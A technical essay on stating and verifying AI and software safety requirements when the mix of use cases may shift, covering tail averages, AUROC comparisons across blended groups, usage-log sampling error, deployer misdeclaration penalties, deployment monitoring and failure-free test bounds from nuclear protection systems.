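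Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves that the tail average of a blend is never below the weighted average of the groups' own tail averages. He does this by calculating how much of each group falls among the worst cases. In the equal blend, the worst 10% contains 15% of group 1's cases and 5% of group 2's. These cases have mean losses of 1 and 2 and make up three quarters and one quarter of the tail, respectively, so the tail average is 1.25.

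The concavity also follows from a standard formula. If L is the loss and E_g denotes an average within group g, the tail average under w is the minimum over t of

t + (1/α) Σ_g w_g E_g[max(L − t, 0)].

For any fixed t, this expression is linear in w, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, as Shapiro and Li note. A concave function can peak anywhere, including in the interior.

Separate checks mislead because they let each group use its own minimising t, the cut-off at which the tail begins. This t is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, but a mixture has only one cut-off for all its cases. A correct check must therefore use the same t in every group. If some t brings the expression to τ or below in each group, the bound holds for every mixture, because the expression is linear in the mixture weights when t is fixed. By the minimax theorem, such a t exists whenever the bound holds for every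 mixture, so this check rejects no system that should pass. In the example, the best common cut-off is about 0.947. The expression then equals 1.47 in both groups, which is the highest value any mixture can reach.

Finance textbooks describe tail averages as convex, but this property applies to adding up losses, as when an investor puts half of her money into each of two assets. It doesn't imply that checking each group is enough. Taking half of each loss in the example gives 1.5 with probability 0.05 and 0.5 otherwise, so the mean of the worst 10% is 1. In a blended population, each person bears the full loss of one group, and the mean of the worst 10% is 1.25. Tselishchev shows that the tail average of the diversified losses can never exceed that of the blended population.

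Blending groups makes no such difference if each case either fails or doesn't. The tail average is then R(w)/α, capped at 1, so no mix is worse than the riskiest group alone. The problem arises when losses vary in size, as they do in most accidents.

A specifier who wants sensitivity to large losses without this problem could use an expectile, the level at which the average excess above it, multiplied by a chosen factor, equals the average shortfall below it. With a factor of nine, the expectiles in the example are 1 for group 1, about 0.64 for group 2 and about 0.95 for the equal blend. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, characterise the convex risk measures for which blending two equally risky distributions leaves the risk unchanged, and expectiles are among them. But an expectile is harder to explain to a regulator than "the average of the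 worst 10%", and few people would know what value to require.

### Comparing failure detectors

Developers often judge a failure detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The detector gives each case a warning score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as one half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because the two cases can come from different groups, the formula multiplies the shares of two groups. This can also happen with harms that arise over several steps.

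A change in the mix of failures alone can greatly change the result. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K, a collection of maths problems, and counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and in a required format. They used AUROC to measure how well a format checker's scores separated successes from failures. As the model's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the checker's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker could still detect badly formatted answers, but the share of failures with the correct format, q, had risen from 16% to 96%. A perfect format checker has an AUROC of 1 − q/2 on this test, so its AUROC would also have fallen, from 0.92 to 0.52.

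The ranking of two checkers can also change with the mix of failures. In another task, where 97% of failures already satisfied the condition being checked, Cieślak and Łubiński found that a perfect checker had an AUROC of 0.515, while an imperfect one had 0.532. The imperfect checker's scores happened to carry a little information about the other reasons for failure. The perfect checker would have had the higher AUROC for any q below 0.64. Only the mix of failures varies here, so each AUROC is linear in q and its extremes are at q = 0 and q = 1.

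When the whole population changes, the failures and the successes both change their mix. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, a preprint, study this case. Call the two detectors S and T, and let d_gh be S's advantage over T in the probability of ranking a failure from group g above a success from group h. The difference between their AUROCs is

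Δ(w) = Σ_g Σ_h w_g w_h R_g(1 − R_h)d_gh / [R(w)(1 − R(w))].

The denominator is positive whenever some cases fail and some succeed, so the sign depends on the numerator, a quadratic form in w. Its terms with g = h compare the detectors within a single group, while the others compare them across groups. Testing each group separately gives no information about the cross-group terms.

Movahhedrad and colleagues construct an extreme example in which half of the cases in every group fail. In group g, detector S gives successes a score of 4g and failures a score of 4g + 1. It separates failures from successes perfectly within each group, but across groups it ranks cases only by group number, so every success in group 3 scores higher than every failure in group 1. Its AUROC is ½ + ½Σ_g w_g², where w_g is group g's share of the mixture. Detector T's scores do not depend on the group, and its AUROC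 is 17/24, or about 0.708, for every mixture.

With three groups, S has an AUROC of 1 in each group and at least 0.75 on any blend of two, but only 0.667 on an equal blend of all three, where T does better. The same construction extends to more groups: for any m smaller than the number of groups, S can do better than T on every blend of up to m groups and worse on the equal blend of all of them. An absolute requirement can fail in the same way. In the three-group example, S meets a minimum AUROC of 0.7 in each group and on any blend of two, but not on the equal blend of all three.

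As with the tail average, the separate checks miss the problem because they don't use a common cut-off. An operator would probably set one alarm level for all cases. At a level of 8.5, detector S works perfectly in group 2, never raises an alarm in group 1 and always raises one in group 3. Measuring the share of failures caught and the share of false alarms in each group at that level would reveal the fault. Both measures are ratios, so their worst values over all mixtures also occur in single groups.

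### Auditing a comparison over all mixtures

Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that comparing two detectors can produce the quadratic form of any symmetric rational matrix, up to a positive scaling factor, even if the failure rate is one half in every group. These forms include the hard cases, so deciding whether S does at least as well as T for every mixture is coNP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle all such questions in polynomial time. The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case, and exact computation is still practical for a handful of groups.

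With more groups, an auditor can check a grid of mixtures in which every share is a multiple of 1/m. Even if S wins at every grid point, it might still lose between them. Movahhedrad and colleagues show that S wins or ties on every mixture if its smallest advantage on the grid is at least 1/m of its largest advantage in any single group. A grid with m = 40 has 12,341 points for four groups but more than three trillion for fifteen, so an audit of many groups has to use a coarser grid, which requires a larger margin.

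Their audit therefore has three possible results:

- Certified: a proven lower bound shows that S does at least as well as T for every mixture in W.
- Reversed: the audit has found a specific mixture for which T wins, along with its distance from the nominal one.
- Unresolved: the data or the computation are insufficient to decide.

For claims about a wider population, the audit replaces each entry of the matrix with a confidence interval. The intervals all hold at once, so the auditor can search the same data for the worst mixture without invalidating the result. Proving the reversal this way takes a lot of data. In simulations of the three-group construction, with 500 runs at each sample size, the audit proved the reversal in no runs with 2,000 cases per group, 32 runs with 8,000 and all 500 runs with 32,000.

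Movahhedrad and colleagues applied the audit to ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. They compared four confidence scores in pairs, as detectors of errors by one fixed image classifier, at three levels of severity, for a total of 18 comparisons. When the groups were the four families of distortion, one score beat the other in every group in 15 comparisons. On held-out images, the audit certified all 15 winners for every mixture of families. When the groups were the fifteen individual distortions, one score beat the other in every group in 14 comparisons. The audit certified 10 of these winners, left 3 unresolved and found a reversal of at least 0.05 for one. That winner was chosen on one set of images and the reversal was found on another, so the change of images may account for some of it.

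Reversals were much more common among methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty. The data were 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks, scored by 35 methods. On the held-out half, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs of methods, and 66 of those 239 rankings reversed on some blend of the tasks. For example, scoring an answer by its probability beat a method based on contradictions between sampled answers on every task, but lost to it by 0.079 on an equal blend of two tasks. Reversals that appear only on blends of three or more tasks are possible in theory, but every reversal in these data appeared on some blend of just two.

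The count of 66 depends heavily on what counts as a correct answer. In one task, the original labels required an exact string match, and a looser rule changed 676 of 2,000 labels. Of 62 reversals found in one half of the data, 55 persisted in the held-out half under the original labels, but only 13 persisted under all three definitions of correctness that Movahhedrad and colleagues tried. Their results describe fixed banks of data from one classifier and one language model, and the team has not yet run a planned replication with human-checked correctness labels.

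Replacing each method's scores with ranks calculated separately within each task removed all 66 reversals. Each method's scores then have nearly the same distribution in every task. If the distributions match exactly, the cross-group terms cancel and the numerator of Δ(w) becomes a weighted sum of the within-group advantages, so winning in every group is enough. But ranking within groups also removes information about which groups are riskier. In the running example, the most worrying 1% of clear-weather trips would get the same scores as the most worrying 1% of snowy trips, although snowy trips fail 200 times as often.

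### Writing the requirement

A requirement should state the measure precisely enough to show how it depends on w. "The monitor must have an AUROC of at least 0.9" could refer to all trips ranked together or to the average of the AUROCs within each kind of weather. The average is appropriate if operators only compare trips made in the same weather, and it is lowest when all trips come from a single group. If operators rank the whole day's trips in one list, they need the pooled AUROC and have to check it on blends of groups. If they act on a fixed alarm level, limits on missed failures and false alarms at that level are easier to verify and closer to what the monitor does in use.

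How the measure varies with the mixture determines how to search W for the worst case. For failure rates, ratios and quantiles, checking the corners of W is enough. Unless W contains every mixture, these corners are blends, such as 84% clear weather, 12% rain and 4% snow. For ratios, filling the riskiest groups first still works if N_g − τD_g replaces the group risk. A tail average may be worst in the interior of W, but any local maximum is also the global one, so a search that keeps moving towards higher values will find the worst mixture in any convex W. A pooled AUROC can have several separate local minima, which makes a local search unreliable. It needs an exact method or a corrected grid, and if the audit is unresolved, the predicate should count as not established.

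Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient set W after seeing the results changes the claim, so the specifier should fix W before the audit. Modest limits on W may not help much. In the held-out language-model data, which of the two methods ranked higher depended on the mixture in 422 of the 595 pairs, and in 358 even when every task had to supply at least 5% of cases.

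## Deciding which mixtures are plausible

A mixture-robust guarantee doesn't cover mixtures outside W. If the taxi company assumes that group C, the snowy trips, will never exceed 4% of cases and a hard winter brings 6%, the average failure rate rises to about 0.0013 and breaks the requirement, even though every calculation was correct. Assuming a limit of 50% would avoid that mistake, but the system could never pass. The company needs evidence for a limit in between. It can look at its usage logs, past changes in the mix, its own plans and who might choose difficult cases on purpose.

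It also has to decide which period the average covers. Snowy trips may make up 2% of a year's trips but nearly all the trips on one day in January. If the requirement applies to each day separately, W has to include the mixture that is all C, and the system must meet the worst-group predicate. With a yearly average, W can be much smaller, but the requirement then allows days on which 2% of all trips fail.

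### Sampling error in usage logs

Even if the true mixture never changes, a log of n trips gives only an estimate of it. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, derive a radius for W that allows for this error. They study how to choose among language models using votes in which people compare two answers. Because different groups of voters prefer different models, they look for a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for picking a model, that has the best win rate under the worst plausible mixture of groups. Their plausible set contains every mixture within a total variation distance r of the estimate. For K groups and n independent observations of group membership, they set

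r = √(K/n) + √((2/n) log(2/δ)),

with a maximum of 1, and prove that the set contains the true mixture with probability at least 1 − δ.

For three groups and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.044 after 10,000 trips and 0.014 after 100,000. The running example allows a radius of about 0.0236, so the company would need a log of roughly 35,500 trips. But this radius is larger than necessary. The proof shows that the absolute errors in the shares add up to at most r, and the total variation distance is half that sum, so a radius of r/2 is enough. With that radius, the company needs only about 8,900 trips.

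Limiting the dangerous group's share directly takes even less data. If 20 of 1,000 logged trips are in C, an exact binomial bound puts C's share at no more than about 2.9%, with 95% confidence. The system passes at that share unless B makes up more than about 80% of trips. The total variation set needs a longer log because it allows for errors in all the shares and assumes that they all add to C's share.

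Both calculations assume that the logged trips are independent, but trips on the same day usually share the same weather. A thousand trips spread over ten days therefore contain only about ten observations of whether it snowed. A log from July would contain no snow, and with enough trips the formula would exclude winter mixtures at a high confidence level. The radius accounts for error in estimating the mixture that produced the log, but not for later changes in that mixture.

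Khalaf and colleagues apply their method to 37,109 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare language models, and group the votes by the language of the prompt. English accounts for 71% of them, Polish for 13%, Russian for 10% and Chinese for 7%. The formula gives a radius of about 0.024 for these data, but the experiments use radii from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0, the lottery puts most of its weight on one model, and larger radii spread it over several. On held-out votes, spreading the weight raises the win rate in the worst-served groups and modestly lowers it in the best-served ones.

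Their theorem treats the preferences within each group as known. But only five Chinese-language votes compared the two models whose order varied most between languages. A company that allows for error in the shares must also allow for error in each group's risk, and that error can be much larger when the group is rare.

### How far usage moves

Records of past use show whether a proposed W would have allowed earlier changes in the mix. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, compares samples of Claude conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) adds daily and hourly data, and eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports changes during the first eight months of 2025. The last column of the table below gives each group's later share divided by its earlier share. For a group that grew, this ratio is the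 smallest cap κ that would have allowed the change.

| Type of use | Earlier share | Later share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) | 0.6 |
| Personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) | 1.2 |
| Educational tasks | 9% (early 2025) | 12% (August 2025) | 1.3 |
| Business and financial tasks | 6% (early 2025) | 3% (August 2025) | 0.5 |
| Personal use, within a week | 35% (weekdays, 2026) | just under 50% (weekends, 2026) | 1.4 |

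Between November and February, seven percentage points moved from coursework to personal use, while the share of other conversations stayed at 46%. That is a total variation distance of 0.07, three times the shift that the taxi example allows. The figures show how quickly a mix can change, but not whether Claude became safer or more dangerous as a result, because the reports don't give a rate of harm for each category of use.

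Anthropic attributes part of the change to winter holidays, when students in some countries had no coursework, and part to new sign-ups by more casual users. Growth is harder to predict than holidays. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* cites figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that monthly US downloads of Claude rose from nearly 670,000 in January 2026 to 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September. A limit on the mixture based on the previous year's users would have barely reflected the people who arrived that spring.

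The difference between weekdays and weekends was about twice as large as the change over three months. A small group's share can vary far more. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. A cap of κ = 2 on each day's mixture would have failed for that group, while the spike would hardly have shown in an average over the whole quarter.

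Extending a trend is also unreliable. eWeek reports that management tasks fell from 5% to 3% of use between early 2025 and August, but Anthropic found that they were back at 5% of Claude.ai conversations by February 2026. An analyst who extended the 2025 decline would have expected the share to keep falling.

A simple alternative is to make W large enough to cover the largest past change over a period as long as the certificate will last. Suppose the company has records of twelve quarterly changes in C's share. If next quarter's change is equally likely to take any rank among the thirteen, the chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is 1 in 13, or about 8%. This is a high risk for a safety guarantee, and the equal-rank assumption fails when the company does something new.

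### Launches and deliberate selection

When the company is about to change the mix, it often knows roughly how. Suppose it plans to open in a mountain town where 75% of trips are in A, 10% in B and 15% in C. The contamination model applies again, with ρ as the town's share of all trips and v as the town's mixture, except that v is now partly known. The town's average risk is about 0.0031, so the overall average reaches the threshold when the town supplies about 18% of trips. The company can stay within W by limiting how many cars it sends there, as long as snowy trips in the mountains are no riskier than the snowy trips it tested.

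Countries also differ in how they use AI systems. Programming and related tasks made up 25.9% of Claude conversations in Uruguay, according to *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*, an El Observador newspaper report on Anthropic's data. The figure for all of Claude.ai in February was 35%. The figures come from different months, so some of the gap may reflect drift. Before launching in a new country, a developer could use the mix in a similar country as a first estimate of v and allow a wide margin around it.

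Past records help little against people who choose cases deliberately. Someone who wants harmful output from a chatbot can put every request into the group that the chatbot handles worst. If the requirement limits the average over all traffic, the operator can treat attackers as contamination and set ρ to the largest fraction of traffic they could supply. In the example, that fraction has to stay below about 2.4%. Limits on requests per account could provide evidence that it does.

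If a single successful attack does lasting damage, the average failure rate is the wrong measure. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, however many harmless requests other people make. The operator needs a low failure rate in every group that attackers can reach, and a limit on how often they can try.

### When the system changes its own mix

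Users whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which reduces their group's share. Hashimoto and colleagues studied this feedback in machine learning in 2018. The feedback can make a system look safer than it is. If half of the customers who travel in snow stop using the taxis, C falls from 2% of trips to about 1%, and the average failure rate drops by more than a third, from 0.00053 to about 0.00033, although no trip has become safer.

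The company might then build its next W around the new log. With κ = 2, C's limit would be about 2%, which is only the share it had before the customers left. They could all come back if a rival service closed. W should therefore include the mixture from before the departures, or the mixture of people who would use the service if it worked well for them. Retraining on the new log could also raise the failure rate in snow, because systems often do badly on groups that are rare in the training data, as in the simulations by Kim and colleagues. That would drive more customers away, and the cycle would repeat.

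Feedback can also increase a dangerous group's share. If human drivers stay home in snow while the robotaxis keep running, snowy trips may make up a larger share of the company's trips than the weather records suggest.

Usage data rarely show how strong these effects are, because people who leave stop producing data. Anthropic found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was still about four points after adjusting for the task, the model, the country and other factors. Long-standing users may have learned to use Claude better, but many unsuccessful users may also have left. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and notes that it doesn't observe people who have stopped using Claude.

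### When the deployer declares the mix

A company that chooses its own W has a reason to leave out the mixtures it would fail. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which a deployer declares a single mixture, an auditor draws test cases from it, and the deployer earns an amount V if the system passes. The deployer can declare a larger share of easy cases than it expects to meet, which raises its chance of passing without improving the system.

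The proposed remedy is a penalty that depends on the cases that later occur. For each case, the regulator compares the declared shares with what happened, counting 1 for the group that the case belonged to and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences. On average, this score is lowest for an honest declaration. If λ is the weight of the penalty, declaring ŵ when the true mixture is w costs the deployer an extra

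λ Σ_g (ŵ_g − w_g)²

on average. The deployer can gain at most V by lying, so it never pays to make the sum of squares larger than V/λ. From this, deVadoss derives a limit on how far the true average risk can exceed the declared one:

½ (R_max − R_min) √(KV/λ).

Quadrupling the penalty halves this limit, but no finite penalty guarantees complete honesty. The benefit of a very small lie grows in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with the square. Some small lie is therefore worth telling as long as the chance of passing varies smoothly with the declared shares.

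The only evidence for how well this works comes from simulation. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight groups each, failure rates between 1% and 12%, and a threshold of 5%. Without a penalty, honest declaration was the deployer's best choice in only 2.4% of them. In the 421 deployments whose true failure rate was above the threshold, the system passed with an average probability of about 46%. With λ = 10V, that probability fell to 0.2%, about the same as with honest declarations.

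The penalty is much weaker against a deployer that hides a small and very dangerous group. In the taxi example, suppose C's true share is 5%, so that the system violates the requirement, and the company declares the old mixture, in which C has 2%. The squared differences add up to only 0.0018. With λ at ten times V, the penalty for the lie is 1.8% of V, so lying is profitable if it raises the chance of passing by two percentage points. The quadratic score gives the same penalty for moving three percentage points between any two groups, however rare or dangerous. A logarithmic score, which also rewards honesty on average, would give a penalty about eight times as large for hiding C as for the same shift between two groups with 45% each.

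Either score requires the regulator to see real traffic. deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms and app stores could supply the records. A system may also change its own mix after the audit, a problem deVadoss leaves open. The deployer would then pay for a difference it didn't declare but may have caused.

If the company declares a set W of mixtures, it will be tempted to make W small. One way to discourage this is to void the certificate whenever the real mixture leaves W, since a smaller W makes it more likely that the company will have to stop operating.

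### Monitoring the mix after release

To enforce such a rule, the operator has to know each case's group, but not whether the case ended in failure. In the scheme deVadoss describes, the certificate lapses after an alarm, after any change to the system or on an expiry date, and a specified fallback takes over. For the taxis, the fallback could be human drivers.

The rule must also specify whether the certificate stays valid when the data are inconclusive. Suppose W limits C to 4% and the operator checks the last 1,000 trips. A lenient rule would void the certificate only when the data show, with 95% confidence, that C exceeds 4%, which takes about 51 snowy trips. If C has risen to 5%, this rule has slightly less than an even chance of voiding the certificate. A strict rule keeps the certificate only while the data show, with the same confidence, that C is below 4%. It voids the certificate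 at 30 snowy trips, so it would almost certainly catch the rise to 5%.

The strict rule raises more false alarms. With C at its nominal 2%, about 2% of checks would raise one, so a set of 40 separate checks would more likely than not include at least one. The company can reduce false alarms by checking longer stretches of trips, but it will then notice real changes later. It could also use weather forecasts to act before the mix changes.

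The monitor should also count cases that fit none of the groups. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the share of such cases can differ between datasets. The paper studies selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence score is high enough, and certifies the system's precision, the share of its answers that are correct. One of the paper's datasets, CLINC150, contains requests to a digital assistant. Requests outside every supported topic made up 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation but 18.18% of the official test data. The certificate applies only to the first mix, so the paper treats the test data as a shifted deployment.

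In a separate experiment, they raised the share of these out-of-scope requests to 30%. The old policy's precision fell to 0.753, well below their usual target of 0.90. They then tried to repair the policy by reweighting the calibration data, which they use to set and certify the confidence threshold. Reweighting multiplies each example's influence by its group's new share divided by the old share, so that the data match the new mix.

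| Policy at 30% out-of-scope requests | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.753 | not reported |
| Reweighted with exact ratios | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweighted with estimated ratios | 0.867 | 0.687 |

With exact ratios, the system met the precision target again but answered fewer than half of the requests. It answered more with estimated ratios, but its precision stayed below the target. Some of the lost coverage probably comes from having less data, because Priye and colleagues matched the exact ratios by discarding calibration examples at random. Going from 6.25% to 30% this way keeps only about a fifth of the examples, and a certificate based on fewer examples needs a larger safety margin.

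Reweighting can't repair a within-group shift. Priye and colleagues simulated one by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Every group kept the same share, so all the ratios equalled 1 and reweighting left the data unchanged. The only remedy they found was to collect new labels (fresh judgements of which answers were correct). When the shift affected 5% of the confident correct answers, new labels restored precision to 0.913, with coverage of 0.517. At 10%, the system obtained no certificate in any run.

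Such a shift is also hard to detect. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic, and it detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. The expiry date on a certificate limits how long a shift can go unnoticed, because the company has to test every group again even if the monitor has detected nothing.

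## Failure-free testing when the deployment profile is uncertain

Once the taxi company has chosen W, it still has to show that the system's failure rates are low enough and decide how many tests each group needs. Engineers who build protection systems for nuclear reactors face the same problem. A protection system must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, such as a coolant leak or a pump failure. Each such event is called a demand, and safety is usually measured by the probability of failure on demand. Demands are divided into classes by type of event. These classes are the groups, and the average risk R(w) is the probability of failure on demand.

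### Tests that follow the operational profile

The operational profile of a piece of software is the distribution of demands it meets in use. When engineers divide the demands into classes, the profile gives each class's share, so "operational profile" is an older name for the mixture w. In statistical testing, engineers generate demands at random from this profile and count the failures. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 sets five conditions for basing a numerical claim on such tests when demands are rare. The test demands must have the same distribution as the demands in operation, the tests must be independent, and there must be an adequate way to detect failures. There must also be more than 100 tests, and the system must pass them all.

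If the system fails each test independently with probability q, it passes all N tests with probability (1 − q)^N. The upper confidence bound on q at confidence 1 − α is the value that makes this probability equal α, because any larger q would make passing every test less likely. This bound is 1 − α^(1/N), which is slightly less than ln(1/α)/N. Since ln(1/α) is about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, a bound of 0.001 takes about 3,000 or 4,600 failure-free tests, respectively.

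Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 per demand. At 99% confidence, that many failure-free tests give an upper bound of about 0.00092. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, asks for about 46,000 failure-free tests to support a claim of 0.0001. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats 0.0001 as the lowest figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. For the UK EPR reactor design, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment, with 50,000 on a simulator as a possible research project, but ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* kept to the regulator's expectation of 50,000.

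Under the guide, the number of tests in each class should also be proportional to how often that class occurs. A class that makes up one demand in 500 would get about ten of 5,000 tests. This is efficient if the profile is right, but much of the safety claim depends on those ten tests if the class turns out to be common.

### A bound for a different mixture

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, remove the condition that tests and deployment have the same mix. Suppose the system passes n_g independent tests in each group g. For given group risks, the probability of this result is

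Π_g (1 − R_g)^(n_g).

The joint confidence region contains every list of group risks under which the system would pass all its tests with probability at least α. If the true risks lie outside the region, the system had a chance below α of doing so. The bound for a mixture w is the highest weighted average risk, Σ_g w_g R_g, of any list in the region.

A computer can find this maximum for a given w, but an exact formula is awkward because m groups give 2^m − 1 candidate solutions. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore use the inequality 1 − R ≤ e^(−R). Replacing each factor by the exponential enlarges the region, so the resulting bound may be too high but never too low. Taking logarithms then gives a simple condition:

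Σ_g n_g R_g ≤ ln(1/α).

The right side works like a budget. Raising R_g by a small amount uses n_g times that amount of the budget and adds w_g times that amount to the average. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the group with the largest ratio of w_g to n_g, which gives

R(w) ≤ max_g (w_g / n_g) · ln(1/α).

The formula can overstate the risk of a group with very few tests because it doesn't cap R_g at 1. If a group has fewer than ln(1/α) tests, or three at 95% confidence, then in the worst case it always fails and adds its entire share to the average. The rest of the budget goes to the group with the next largest ratio. For example, an untested group with a share of 0.01% adds 0.0001 to the bound, whereas the formula would make the bound infinite.

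Let N be the total number of tests and ŵ_g = n_g/N the share of tests in group g. The bound then equals the ordinary one, ln(1/α)/N, multiplied by the scale factor

S = max_g (w_g / ŵ_g).

The scale factor S is 1 if the deployment mix matches the test mix. If group C, the snowy trips, supplied 2% of the tests but makes up 5% of deployment, S is 2.5. This is also the smallest cap κ that would allow the new mixture. As with that cap, we can imagine selecting N/S of the tests to match the new mix. From 3,000 tests with 60 in snow, we could select 1,200 that include all 60, so that 5% are in snow. Other researchers had already suggested discarding tests that don't fit a new profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo formally justify doing so.

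The scale factor also applies to bounds that don't come from testing, such as those from a formal proof. Since w_g ≤ S ŵ_g for every group, R(w) is at most S times R(ŵ), so multiplying any valid bound on the average at ŵ by S gives a valid bound at w. In the running example, this turns the nominal average of 0.00053 into a limit of 0.00133 when C reaches 5%. The true average is then 0.00113. The limit is higher because it allows for all the failures occurring in C.

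### A class with only six tests

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the bound with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. In the shifted mixture, class 3's share rises by ten percentage points and class 5's falls by the same amount.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share after shift | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51.0 |
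| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

If the deployment profile matches the test profile, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.001. After the shift, the formula gives 0.051 and the exact calculation gives 0.040. They differ because the formula's exponential approximation is poor for a class with only six tests. In the exact worst case, class 3 fails 39% of the time, since a class with that failure rate would still pass all six tests with probability 5%.

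The bound is forty times higher after the shift, but the system isn't necessarily forty times more dangerous, since class 3 might never fail. The first bound was low because class 3 was rare, so its failure rate hardly mattered, and the tests provided very little evidence about that rate.

The remedy, which Bishop and Povyakalo call padding, is to run extra tests in the classes that might grow. To cover a possible gain of Δ in a class's share, testers add NΔ tests to that class, or 300 tests for a gain of ten percentage points. Class 3 then has 306 tests, and the bound for the shift in the table returns to 0.001. If another class gains the ten points instead, the worst case is now class 1, whose 234 tests would have to cover 17.8% of demands, for a bound of about 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table gives 0.0022, apparently a misprint, since their text gives a 2.3-fold increase.) With 300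 extra tests in every class, or 4,500 tests in total, the original bound holds whichever classes gain up to ten points.

An earlier formula by Ehrenberger replaces the maximum of the ratios w_g/n_g with their average, weighted by the shares w_g, so its bound is never higher than the one from the formula above and can be much lower. Bishop and Povyakalo report a bound of about 0.002 for the shifted mixture. The formula as they print it gives about 0.006, which is still less than a sixth of the exact bound. Ehrenberger's formula in effect treats the undetected risk as spread over the classes, but all of it could be in class 3.

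### Planning tests for a set of mixtures

The joint confidence region doesn't depend on w, so the bound holds for all mixtures at once with the same confidence. Testers can run the tests before they know the deployment mix and use the results again if it changes. To cover a plausible set W, let u_g be the largest share that group g has in any mixture in W. The mixture-robust predicate then holds with confidence 1 − α if the system passes every test and each group has at least

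n_g = u_g · ln(1/α) / τ

tests. Bishop and Povyakalo give this formula for the case where every class has the same upper limit. The largest share of each group is all that matters here, because the worst case puts all the undetected risk in one group.

For the taxis, with τ = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the formula gives the following numbers. The middle row uses the earlier limits of at most 12% for B and 4% for C, and allows A to make up all the trips.

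| Mixtures covered | Tests in A | Tests in B | Tests in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 2,697 | 240 | 60 | 2,997 |
| B at most 12%, C at most 4% | 2,996 | 360 | 120 | 3,476 |
| Every mixture | 2,996 | 2,996 | 2,996 | 8,988 |

Covering every mixture takes about 2,996 failure-free tests per group, which also establishes the worst-group predicate. Fifty groups would need nearly 150,000 tests. Covering only the mixtures within moderate limits on each group's share takes far fewer. The total is roughly the number of tests for a single mixture multiplied by the sum of the upper limits, here 1 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 1.16. Good evidence that snow will never exceed 4% of trips therefore reduces the number of tests needed in snow by almost 2,900.

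For classes expected to be very rare, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests, such as five each. Fifty such classes would add at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Each class could then grow to about 0.1% of demands without raising the bound. For a class expected once in a million demands, that is a thousandfold increase. The minimum gives much less protection if the class could grow to 1%.

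When testers can't set any limits on the deployment mix, running the same number of tests in each group minimises the worst possible scale factor, which then equals the number of groups. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy tested relays that protect the motors of gas circulators in nuclear power stations. Each of four protection functions had a weight of 0.25, so the scale factor for any other mix of those functions is at most four. The programme, which also included tests outside the statistical profile, supported a claim that the failure probability was below 0.01 and cost roughly £50,000 to £70,000.

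### From code segments to language models

Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002) also deals with changes of profile, but uses segments of program code instead of classes of demand. Its scale factor is the average, weighted by segment length, of how much more often each segment runs under the new profile. For a reactor-trip program whose later inputs were concentrated at the extremes, the factor was about 346 when the test inputs were normally distributed, because the tests had rarely run the code that handles extreme values. It was only 1.2 when the test inputs were uniformly distributed. Unlike the 2017 bound, this method needs an estimate of how many faults remain in the program.

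Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, apply the budget argument to systems whose components engineers can only test separately. They look at every set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, and find the one with the fewest tests in total. The bound is ln(1/α) divided by that total. For a system that works as long as two of its three components do, the total is the combined number of tests on the two least-tested components. The calculation doesn't assume that components fail independently, an assumption that would be hard to defend for software. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) uses linear programming to find the best division of tests among the components.

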